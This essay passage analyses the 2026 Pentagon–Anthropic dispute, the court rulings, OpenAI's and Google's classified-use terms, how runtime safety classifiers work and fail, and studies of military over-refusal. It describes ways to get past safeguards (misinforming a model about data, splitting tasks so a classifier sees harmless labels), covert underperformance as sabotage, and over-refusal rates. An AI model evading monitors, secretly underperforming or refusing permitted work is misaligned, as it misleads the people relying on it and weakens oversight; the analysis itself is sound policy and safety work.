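In arguing its case, the Pentagon also treats two kinds of limit as one. The restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop were contract terms, which could not make Claude stop in the middle of an operation. The refusals that the Pentagon feared come from training. If Anthropic had signed the clause on 27 February, it would have removed the contract terms without changing any of the trained refusals.

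### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's main argument was that it knew what its product could and could not do. Amodei told Michael on 15 January that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave because nobody would check the model's answer before the weapon fired.

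The reasons for the surveillance limit were more mixed. One reason was reliability, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Another was that, as Anthropic argued, AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. An agency might lawfully hold scattered records about millions of people but do little with them because its staff could not read them all, whereas a language model can. If the law does not prohibit this, a clause that permits every lawful use also permits it.

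Better models would weaken some of these reasons and strengthen others. If the objection to autonomous weapons is that Claude makes too many errors, Anthropic should lift the limit once tests show that it no longer does, and should be able to say which tests would show this. But a more capable model makes mass surveillance easier, so better models are no reason to drop the limit on surveillance.

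Anthropic gave moral reasons for its limits as well as engineering ones. It said that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and Reuters reports that it opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. The Pentagon was therefore right that moral judgement played a part, although a company may refuse to sell something for moral reasons.

Anthropic's past dealings with the Pentagon also helped the company. Both limits had been in place throughout, yet the Pentagon had granted Anthropic its clearance and its 2025 contract. In June 2025 the department and the General Services Administration also authorised Claude for sensitive unclassified work at the highest level of cloud security certification. The record contains no sign that anyone at the department had identified a supply chain risk before 2 March 2026.

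Harlow argued that the history favoured the government, because officials had known Anthropic's views on safety for years and worked with it anyway, so the speech alone could not have prompted the designation. A buyer may also change its mind about terms it once accepted, particularly when it plans to use a product more widely. That explains why the Pentagon might want a new contract, but not how the old limits came to make the company a danger.

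Michael Mongan, Anthropic's lawyer, also argued that a saboteur would sign whatever the Pentagon asked for and do the damage later, rather than start a public argument about two clauses. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help move the department to another supplier. These points answer the accusation of sabotage well, but they don't address the fear of an accidental refusal, because an honest company can still deliver a model that refuses requests it should carry out.

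Mongan also accused the government of changing its story. Michael's memorandum had mainly warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. When Anthropic showed that it had no access to a delivered model, the government's lawyers turned to restrictions a future version might contain. Mongan took this as evidence of a pretext. That may be right, but the later argument is stronger and deserves an answer whatever the government's motives.

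### Two rulings under two laws

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The statute before her dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalised technology industry had left the department's networks open to attack. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. She held that Anthropic did not meet this definition and that the government had punished it for speaking in public.

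Judge Lin's evidence for retaliation came largely from the officials themselves. Hegseth announced the punishment with a complaint about Anthropic's "arrogance", a day after Amodei's public statement. Shortly before, he had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. Michael's email about being "very close" came after the designation. By the spring, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cyber defense. Lin thought none of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

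The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. They read it to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and held that a bad motive is unnecessary. The majority was willing to assume that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but said that what counted was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny.

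| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct does the law cover? | An adversary who sabotages or subverts a system | Any person who manipulates a product, whatever the motive |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon thought essential |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it needed notice and a chance to respond beforehand | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
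| Did the Pentagon have to try milder steps? | The law requires it to find that none are reasonably available, and the record shows none that it considered | Hegseth could make a clean break without examining every use of Claude |
| What happens to the designation? | The court set it aside | It stands |

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. The majority said that it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under her narrower definition. But the courts also disagree about why the Pentagon acted. They considered the same weeks and many of the same statements, and Judge Lin concluded that the Pentagon was punishing speech, while the majority concluded that a negotiation had failed. Her reading better fits the public posts and the order to contractors to cut all ties with the company. The majority's fits the emails, which were about contract language.

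Both rulings leave the Pentagon free to buy AI elsewhere. Judge Lin said so explicitly, and Anthropic never claimed a right to the contract. The Pentagon could have ended the relationship through what Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls "ordinary procurement channels". The courts had to decide what else the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, so neither ruling settles which limits a military model should have.

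Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had read the law far too broadly. The law lists "manipulate" beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she took it to mean similarly subversive and deceptive conduct. She thought Congress had not meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

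The majority's reading seems to have few natural limits. Every large developer trains its models to decline some requests, so a Secretary could describe any of them as manipulating a product to deny its function. Exclusion would then depend mostly on which companies the Secretary trusts.

Henderson's distinction also helps in designing a model. If a model declines a task and says so, the user can do the work another way. If it secretly gives a worse answer, for example by leaving the best aircraft off a list of options, it misleads someone who is relying on it, which is much closer to sabotage. Developers therefore have a strong reason to train models never to underperform in secret, even where they think a refusal is right. On the majority's reading, however, refusing openly may not protect the company in court.

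On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's claim that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Judge Lin's order blocks the government-wide ban and the directive that contractors cut ties with Anthropic.

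### Who should decide

Hegseth said the President and the American people should decide, not "unelected tech executives". The D.C. Circuit majority likewise wrote that the President and the Secretary of War must balance the competing risks. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, an America First Policy Institute statement, that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Some developers agree. In March, OpenAI head Sam Altman told employees that they might approve of one strike and disapprove of another, but "you don't get to weigh in on that", according to a partial transcript that CNBC reviewed and Techdirt quoted.

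There is a lot to be said for this view, since voters can remove a government, and commanders know things about an operation that neither the developer nor the model can know. But a limit to lawful uses is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The department's own lawyers initially decide what the law allows, often in secret, so an officer who asks whether a use is lawful will usually get the answer from the same institution that wants the use. Courts also hesitate to intervene in wartime. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it cited its reluctance to manage how the department obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict".

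Anthropic claimed a narrower role for the developer than its critics suggested. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic wanted to rule out two categories of use in advance. The case for letting the company set such limits is strongest on reliability, because the developer has evidence from training and testing that a customer lacks. The case is weaker on moral questions, because Anthropic's engineers have no special moral expertise and the public cannot vote them out.

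A developer's limits also apply only to its own product. By September the Pentagon had moved nearly all its classified work to other companies' models, so Anthropic's restrictions no longer had much effect there. If every leading developer imposed the same restrictions, the Pentagon could not avoid them by switching companies, and Hegseth's complaint about a corporate veto would be much more persuasive.

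Legislation could solve that problem, since a statute applies to every vendor and to the department itself, and it stays in force when the Secretary changes. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, filed *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) in support of Anthropic, along with a brief arguing that existing law is inadequate for AI-enabled domestic surveillance. If they are right, the best remedy is for Congress to change the law, because a promise in one company's contract can be dropped at the next negotiation.

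The statutes in these two cases date from 2010 and 2018, before anyone was running a language model in a targeting system, so judges have had to apply them to a dispute Congress did not foresee. A law can forbid a category of use, but it can't easily specify what a model should do with a target list in which one entry might be a school. Until Congress acts, the Pentagon and its suppliers will keep settling these questions in contracts that the public rarely sees.

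Some people think that nobody should be deciding this, because a language model should have no part in killing people, however well it works. The Google employees whose protest led their company to leave Project Maven in 2018 objected to the military work itself, so better accuracy would not have met their objection. One argument for this view is that killing requires someone who can understand what is at stake and answer for it, and that software makes it too easy for everyone involved to feel that someone else made the decision. Defenders of military AI reply that tired people with poor information kill civilians too, and that better analysis could save some of them.

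Neither side in the lawsuits holds this view. Anthropic accepted Claude supporting intelligence analysis and operational planning, and kept only its two limits. A developer that does hold the view can decline to sell to the military. That policy is honest and easy to understand, although another company may take the work, as Palantir did when it became Maven's main partner after Google left. Training a model to refuse everything connected with weapons would be a poor substitute, because the model would also refuse to tell an analyst that the building in a target folder is a clinic.

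These positions are easier to reconcile once the decision is split into parts. The government, acting under the law, should decide whether an operation goes ahead. Any ban on a use that applies to every supplier should come from Congress. A developer should say what its model cannot do reliably, and should be free to withhold the product if the customer ignores the warning. None of this requires the model to enforce a contract by guessing an operation's purpose.

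The Pentagon has a fair claim to know in advance what a model will refuse. With each new version, a developer could supply a list of the kinds of request it has trained the model to decline, with examples and test results, and the department could check these before approving the model. The list would not include accidental refusals like those at the CDC, because the developer doesn't know about them either. The platform needs a quick way to hand tasks refused by accident to a person or another model.

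## OpenAI's Pentagon agreement: safeguards run by the developer

On 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. It accepted the clause allowing any lawful use, which Anthropic had refused. But OpenAI says it kept the right to run its own safeguards around the model while the military uses it, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. A developer with that right could notice some misuse and mistakes as they happen.

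OpenAI published part of the terms a day later in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company rules out three uses, which it calls red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The model runs only on cloud servers, not on edge devices, which are computers inside or close to a drone, vehicle or weapon. OpenAI runs and can update what it calls a safety stack, a set of runtime safeguards that includes classifiers. It does not supply versions of the model without safety training. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

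OpenAI said this gave the deal more guardrails than any earlier classified deployment, arguing that other developers had weakened their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. That criticism fits Claude Gov, whose monitor recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not read. Whether OpenAI's version does better depends on the contract's wording and technical details, and the public has seen little of either.

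### The words on autonomous weapons

The contract paragraph that OpenAI published begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes". A later sentence bars the Pentagon from using it to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...".

Suppose a commander wants the model to pick out vehicles and send attack orders to a group of drones, with nobody confirming each attack. The contract forbids this only if some other rule already requires a person to control that weapon. The Pentagon would have to obey that rule anyway, so the clause mainly gives OpenAI grounds to end the contract.

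There may be very few such rules. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, written in consultation with an expert in national security law, reports no known statute specifically about autonomous weapons, only Pentagon policy. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate" human judgment but does not define it. The Pentagon decides what is appropriate and can rewrite the directive.

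OpenAI answers that the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies "as they exist today". Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, said the company meant the law at the time of signing. Howard and Versweyveld argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) that American courts would not read it that way. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), for example, the Supreme Court read a promise to follow all applicable statutes as including statutes that Congress passed later. Parties who want to fix the law at one date normally write an explicit freezing clause, and the published text has none.

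Some of their precedents fit poorly because they concern laws that later prohibited what a contract had promised, such as a railway's free lifetime passes. With autonomous weapons, the fear is that the Pentagon will loosen its policy, and a buyer can promise to use a product more narrowly than the law requires, as the Pentagon once did with Anthropic. So the outcome depends on the wording, which doesn't help OpenAI much. The paragraph cites the directive by date, 25 January 2023, only in a sentence about testing autonomous systems. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date.

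### The March amendment

Most of the public criticism concerned surveillance, and so did the changes to the agreement. On 2 March OpenAI published new language barring the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the contract had previously named only "private information", which left out location and browsing records from data brokers. The two sides had not yet signed the new language when Axios reported it. Altman admitted that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Critics objected to the word "intentionally" because an agency can collect Americans' data while targeting foreigners and call the collection incidental.

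OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the models without a new agreement. This affects targeting because those agencies include the NGA, whose analysts work with satellite imagery. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, said in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) that excluding these agencies would seem to keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. He did not believe the contract contained that exclusion. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but the published additions do not contain the exclusion either.

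The sentence on autonomous weapons did not change. A few days after the deal, Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's national security policy lead, said that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. The parties had given themselves three months to settle open questions, including the technical mechanisms. So when OpenAI said it was confident that its models could not power autonomous weapons, the two sides had not yet agreed on all the safeguards it was relying on.

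### What a classifier can detect

A classifier in this position checks each prompt sent to the model and each answer it returns. It can let the text through, flag it for a person or block it. It works best when the problem is visible in the text. For example, it could catch a request to leave a clinic out of a target nomination, or a series of outputs in which the model sends coordinates and then a command to fire.

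A classifier could also catch mass surveillance fairly well if it compares requests with one another. Profiling a million people takes many requests, so a classifier that missed half of them would still flag plenty. A single unlawful strike would be harder to catch because it may involve only one suspicious request, or none.

The classifier cannot detect how an answer is used. Suppose the platform sends the model descriptions of three vehicles, and the model returns an estimate of how likely each is to be the missile launcher. In one version of the software, an analyst compares the estimates with the drone video before anyone nominates a target. In another, the platform puts the highest-scoring vehicle straight into a drone's attack queue. The classifier processes the same text in both cases. It also cannot detect whether the commander read a warning or approved the strike without opening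 it.

Amodei raised this problem in a memo to Anthropic's staff on the day OpenAI announced its deal. According to The Decoder, he wrote that a model lacks information on whether a human is in the loop or whether the data it is analysing came from Americans, and that users could often get past refusals by "just misinforming the model about the data". He called such safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. After the memo leaked, he apologised for its tone, according to Fortune (2026).

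OpenAI told critics that it does not depend on any one safeguard. It said the classifiers, the cloud-only design, the cleared staff, the contract and existing law would all have to fail before someone crossed a red line. That argument is sound only if the layers fail for different reasons. A false statement about where some data came from could fool the model, the classifier and an engineer who reads the same text.

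Amodei's percentages are a competitor's impression, but his technical point holds for every rule that depends on purpose or on what people do later. It is weaker when the text alone shows that a rule was broken.

Classifier errors are another difficulty. Suppose a platform sends 100,000 requests a day, ten of which cross a red line, and a classifier catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The classifier would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. These figures are invented, but when violations are rare, most alarms are false. If the classifier blocked every request it flagged, the military would lose about 1,000 legitimate answers a day, some of them during operations. If it only flagged them, cleared staff would have about 1,000 secret messages to read each day, and might not reach a real violation until after a strike.

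It would therefore make sense to block only a few things that a classifier can recognise with near certainty, such as a command to release a weapon with no approval record attached. Staff could review the doubtful cases later. The platform should also show when a safeguard has blocked an answer and who can unblock it, because an analyst who sees an empty box may conclude that the model found nothing.

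The same classifier could be more useful for comparing the model's answers with their source text than for judging a request's purpose, which it often lacks the information to do. If a source describes a building as a school and the model's summary omits the word, the classifier could restore the warning. The Intercept noted in March that OpenAI had not explained what its safety stack consists of, so it is unclear whether it includes such a check.

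### Can a cloud model control a weapon?

OpenAI argued that its agreement could not lead to fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model running on an edge device. Astral Codex Ten replied that a model in the cloud can steer a drone over a network, as a human pilot does from a distant base.

Suppose a drone circling the warehouse sends a picture to a server every few seconds, and a language model on the server selects a vehicle to attack. A small program on the drone then flies it to the target. The language model runs only in the cloud, but it has selected what the drone attacks. If nobody confirms that selection, the system is an autonomous weapon in any ordinary sense.

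OpenAI's claim is correct for some weapons. A drone whose connection is jammed cannot reach a server, and a missile in its last second of flight has no time to get an answer from a large model. The cloud-only rule keeps OpenAI's models out of those weapons, but it doesn't prevent their use in a slower attack over a working link, which the military has good reason to maintain.

Before OpenAI signed, Anthropic had considered a similar arrangement in its own talks with the Pentagon and turned it down, according to Hvylya, a news site relaying a report in The Atlantic. Anthropic reasoned that modern drone networks include cloud data centres, so the boundary between cloud and edge is "less a wall and more of a gradient". It also expected the military to connect drones to the most capable models whenever possible.

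Keeping the model in the cloud still makes some uses in weapons easier to detect, because every request has to pass through servers where OpenAI can run a classifier. A copy on the drone could run unmonitored. Cloud deployment doesn't make those uses impossible, though, and the platform's design can hide them. If the model returns only "vehicle 2" and another program turns this into an attack order, OpenAI's classifier receives a harmless label.

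Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reports that OpenAI's bid in a Pentagon contest for drone software covered turning spoken commands into digital instructions, but not drone control, weapon integration or target selection. That distinction is less clear in practice, because if an operator says "hit the one on the left" and the model translates it, what happens next depends on software that somebody else wrote.

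### Who controls the safeguards

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, which is hard to reconcile with its agreement to all lawful purposes and Hegseth's earlier statement that no vendor would hold a veto. If the safeguards block only what is already unlawful, they help enforce the law but do not protect OpenAI's red lines where the law is looser. If they also block some lawful uses, the Pentagon has accepted a technical veto from OpenAI shortly after punishing Anthropic for asking for a contractual one. Astral Codex Ten reports that OpenAI's Boaz Barak suggested the safeguards may block some lawful uses, but OpenAI had not published a clause that guarantees this. Altman told employees that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the contract.

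OpenAI's arrangement also gives it more power during an operation than Anthropic had. It can update a classifier in the middle of a war, and a badly tuned update could block requests that worked the day before. A developer with this power should test updates on realistic military requests, warn users before each change, and be able to restore the previous version quickly.

The contract records that Biddle obtained for The Intercept run to more than 400 pages and cover all four companies. They include OpenAI's amended contract, dated 27 February, which has a section headed "System Oversight". The government blacked out the whole section, so readers cannot tell whether it gives OpenAI oversight of the Pentagon's use, gives the Pentagon oversight of OpenAI's safeguards, or does both.

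*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of the contract in the records that asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was the department's draft, that it rejected the language, and that the final contract does not contain it. There is some evidence against that account. Biddle had asked only for final contracts, and the document was not labelled a draft. A separate document that both parties signed on 6 February also indicates that OpenAI accepted a version with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation within hours.

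OpenAI's account confirms that the Pentagon proposed the language, whatever OpenAI ultimately signed. The request is understandable from a customer that fears losing a model in mid-operation. But under this wording, every refusal counts as a fault, even a refusal to omit the clinic from the target folder. A contract could instead list the legitimate tasks on which refusals should be rare.

### What cleared staff can add

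Engineers who work alongside users can find out things that a classifier cannot. The February amendment lets OpenAI place engineers with combatant commands and other units that support military operations, to help government employees set up and use the system. An engineer near a targeting cell could learn that a function feeds a target list, that its "exercise" label is out of date, or that officers approve everything the system suggests. The engineer could also report an over-refusal the same day. With Claude Gov, a user would have had to find a way to get that report to someone at Anthropic with a clearance.

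Still, helping a customer is a different job from monitoring it, and an engineer who questions a strike may not be welcome afterward. According to Axios, the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic came to include the Pentagon's claim, which Anthropic denies, that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns after the Maduro raid. The department, with more than two million service members, is also too large for a few engineers to track how it uses a model. The expert Astral Codex Ten consulted doubted that the Pentagon would give OpenAI staff a meaningful part in sensitive work. A researcher "in the loop" could be reviewing flagged prompts every morning or just attending a monthly meeting.

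Biddle reports that under the July 2025 contracts, all four companies may also receive test datasets for military uses and briefings on operations, and that they take part in simulated exercises with the Pentagon. OpenAI could use such material to check, without reading live prompts, whether its model drops warnings from target lists. The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls that a conflict of interest and prefers independent assessments. Her objection is strongest for broad forecasts, which outsiders can hardly check. It applies less to tests on the Pentagon's own data, provided the Pentagon also sees the failures.

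### Google's and xAI's terms

Google signed its agreement for classified work on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that the company amended an existing contract to give the Pentagon access through an API, which lets other software call the model. The main difference from OpenAI's terms is in the safeguards. Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to The Information, as relayed by CGTN (2026).

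xAI had agreed to all lawful use in February, as Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported. Press accounts of that deal mention no terms on safeguards.

| Question | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | All lawful use | All lawful use |
| Who may adjust the safety filters? | OpenAI, by its own account | Google must help adjust them at the government's request | No terms reported |
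| Autonomous weapons | Barred where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight and control | No terms reported |
| Oversight section in the released records | Present, fully redacted | None | None |

The last row is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI's contract is the only one for classified deployment among the records. The Intercept is still waiting for the others, and Google and xAI may have oversight terms that nobody outside has seen.

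Google's wording on weapons is broader than OpenAI's in that it expressly covers target selection, but it is also weaker. The parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" such purposes, which reads more like a shared wish than a prohibition. The agreement also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that hundreds of Google employees had asked their chief executive to refuse classified work, warning that harmful uses could happen without their knowledge.

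A duty to adjust filters on request can be reasonable, because a filter made for the public would stop much of what an intelligence analyst legitimately does. But the reported wording doesn't distinguish a filter that blocks talk of explosives from a check that keeps the word "school" in a summary. The customer should be able to change the filter without resistance from Google, but not remove the check, because the officers who rely on the summary would not know the check was gone.

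### What has happened since

ChatGPT is now in Maven, but how it got there is unclear. In March, a person familiar with OpenAI's plans said the company was not working with Palantir on defence projects, The Decoder reported. It is also unclear from public accounts whether Maven's requests now pass through classifiers that OpenAI runs, or how much of a task reaches those classifiers when Palantir's software splits it up.

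More is known about the unclassified side. According to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026), OpenAI announced a custom ChatGPT for GenAI.mil in February, and the Pentagon approved it on 31 August after months of security testing. Security testing protects a network and its data, but it does not necessarily show whether a model reports uncertainty about a target.

For the classified networks, neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has published how many requests the safeguards block, how often the blocks are mistaken, or whether staff have found a breach. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told Biddle that the signed agreement does not allow OpenAI's technology to be used "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract language OpenAI has published on the subject is narrower and applies only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control.

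## Military refusal tests: when declining helps and when it harms

The Pentagon fears that a model will decline a request in mid-operation, and it has proposed "minimal refusal rates" for OpenAI. Both the fear and the proposal depend on how often models refuse military requests. Two studies from 2026 measured this and got nearly opposite results. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7 per cent of the questions in one study and none in the other.

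### Questions that veterans expected models to refuse

For the harder test in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) wanted questions that soldiers actually ask often but that a model might treat as unsafe. US Army veterans wrote the 221 questions without AI, and the main writer had served 20 years in the Special Forces. The researchers tested 31 public models and three military ones on these questions.

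To count refusals, a program first searched each response for phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm unable". If it found one, another language model judged whether the tested model had refused for reasons of safety or policy, deflected (by giving only generic material or changing the subject), or lacked the knowledge to answer. Blank responses formed a separate group because they probably came from runtime safeguards, which a customer can remove more easily than trained behavior. All other responses counted as answers. The researchers had tried using the judging model alone, but it marked many full answers as refusals, apparently because the violent content triggered its own safety training.

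| Model | Answered (%) | Refused (%) | Deflected (%) | Blank (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7 | 33.8 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1 | 41.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 54.6 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 2.1 |
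| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6 | 83.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7 | 69.7 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.5 | 94.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0 | 96.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.2 refused about twice as often as Claude 4.5 Opus, although it was Anthropic that the Pentagon excluded, partly over the danger of refusals. These are public versions, and the versions on classified networks may behave quite differently. Grok 4.1 Fast refused twice as often when it reasoned before answering, so more reasoning does not by itself prevent over-refusal. Military training does not reliably prevent it either, since EdgeRunner 20B, a military adaptation of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused almost exactly as often as the original.

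The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so the refusal rates do not describe ordinary military work. Suppose one request in 200 on a platform resembles theirs. A model that refuses 95 per cent of those and no others would refuse about half a per cent of all requests, though these might include some of the most urgent. The test also doesn't measure whether an answer is right. A confident mistake counts as an answer, and so does a vague reply that contains none of the listed phrases.

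FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that armed forces need models designed for military use from the ground up. All 20 authors work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military language models and would benefit if buyers agreed. Their refusal counts look fairly reliable, since two other judge models agreed with theirs about 99 per cent of the time. But they did not release the veterans' questions, so outsiders cannot check whether a careful officer would want a model to decline some of them. They would still keep safety behaviours that don't stop soldiers from carrying out a mission.

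### Multiple-choice questions about the rules

The study with few refusals, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models know the rules of war. Its 519 multiple-choice questions came from the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, Marine Corps training material on the rules of engagement, and the Joint Ethics Regulation, which covers service members' professional conduct. Claude, GPT and Gemini models turned passages from these documents into questions, which people checked against the source text. The US Navy's research office paid for part of the work.

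One question describes an attack on a valuable target that will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct option allows the attack only if the expected civilian harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions. One wrong option forbids any attack that would kill a civilian, and the other gives civilians no protection from incidental harm.

The 20 models in the published results averaged from 81.1 per cent correct (Mistral 7B) to 95.4 per cent (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0). Fourteen of them refused nothing. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most, but only nine questions, or 1.7 per cent. Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some of the refusals. The refusal rates may be slightly too high, because any output other than A, B or C counted as a refusal.

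The accuracy scores call for some caution. The wrong options are often so extreme that a model can easily rule them out, yet the best models still got about one question in 20 wrong. They did worse on the treatment of detainees and on moral judgement than on clear-cut rules. Johns and colleagues do not consider a high score evidence that a model is ready to act alone.

The studies differ so much mainly because some questions ask about a rule and others ask for operational help. The answer to the question about 15 civilians is in a published manual, and choosing option B gives nobody a new way to hurt people. A soldier who asks how to attack a particular kind of position wants information to act on. The researchers also selected their questions in opposite ways. The ARMOR team removed violent content by hand so that keywords would not trigger safety filters, while the veterans looked for subjects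 that trigger them. A model can therefore know the law of war well and still decline to help a soldier apply it.

Neither test contains requests that the model *should* refuse. Both count every refusal as a failure, so a model that would leave a clinic out of a target nomination could still get a perfect refusal score. A better test would pair each legitimate request with a similar one that the model should refuse. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) does this for civilian subjects by keeping the task fixed and changing the apparent intent. Models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently between matched versions, and some changed their response after a minor rewording. A military version could ask for a summary of a target folder, and then for the same summary with the clinic left out.

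### How civilian training produces over-refusal

Developers teach refusal largely by training a model on harmful requests paired with replies that decline, until it tends to reply that way. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that the model also learns to refuse in response to harmless wording in those requests. One of their examples is a request for how to break into an office filing cabinet and steal documents. The harmless version is a request to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally.

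Before safety training, a small Llama model refused 3.6 per cent of such cleaned-up requests. After training on harmful examples alone, it refused all of them. It still refused 71 per cent when the training gave most of its weight to ordinary requests with helpful answers. Refusals can also extend to unrelated requests. In one experiment, the model refused 96 per cent of a set of school maths problems even though the training mix included about 22,000 general-purpose helpful examples. When Xue and colleagues replaced those examples with 248 harmless ones that closely resembled the harmful requests, refusals of the maths problems fell to 1 per cent, but the share of harmful requests that got through on one safety test rose from 1.4 to 8 per cent.

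Correct examples may not remove the problem entirely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) followed a small Qwen model through safety training and found that its chance of refusing a perfectly normal prompt rose to about 10 per cent along the way. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain how this can happen even when the training data pair each harmless request with a helpful answer. They define a margin for each request *x*:

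m(x) = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful answer | x)

When the margin is above zero, the model is more likely to give that refusal than that helpful answer. Harmful examples change the model's weights in very similar directions, so their effects add up. For a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, the combined change tends to raise the margin and can outweigh the effect of the correct example. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the two kinds of request looked distinct in the middle layers but increasingly overlapped in the later ones.

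These experiments used small models and simpler training than commercial models receive, so the percentages will not carry over, but the mechanism fits military work well. Words such as "strike", "payload" and "kill" probably appear often in the harmful requests that a developer collects and seldom in the helpful examples, because few members of the public have a good reason to ask how to hit a convoy. Commercial incentives also favor refusal, because a harmful answer to a member of the public may cause a scandal, whereas a specialist whose question the model declines may never complain. The CDC's trouble with Claude is known only because Anthropic heard about it.

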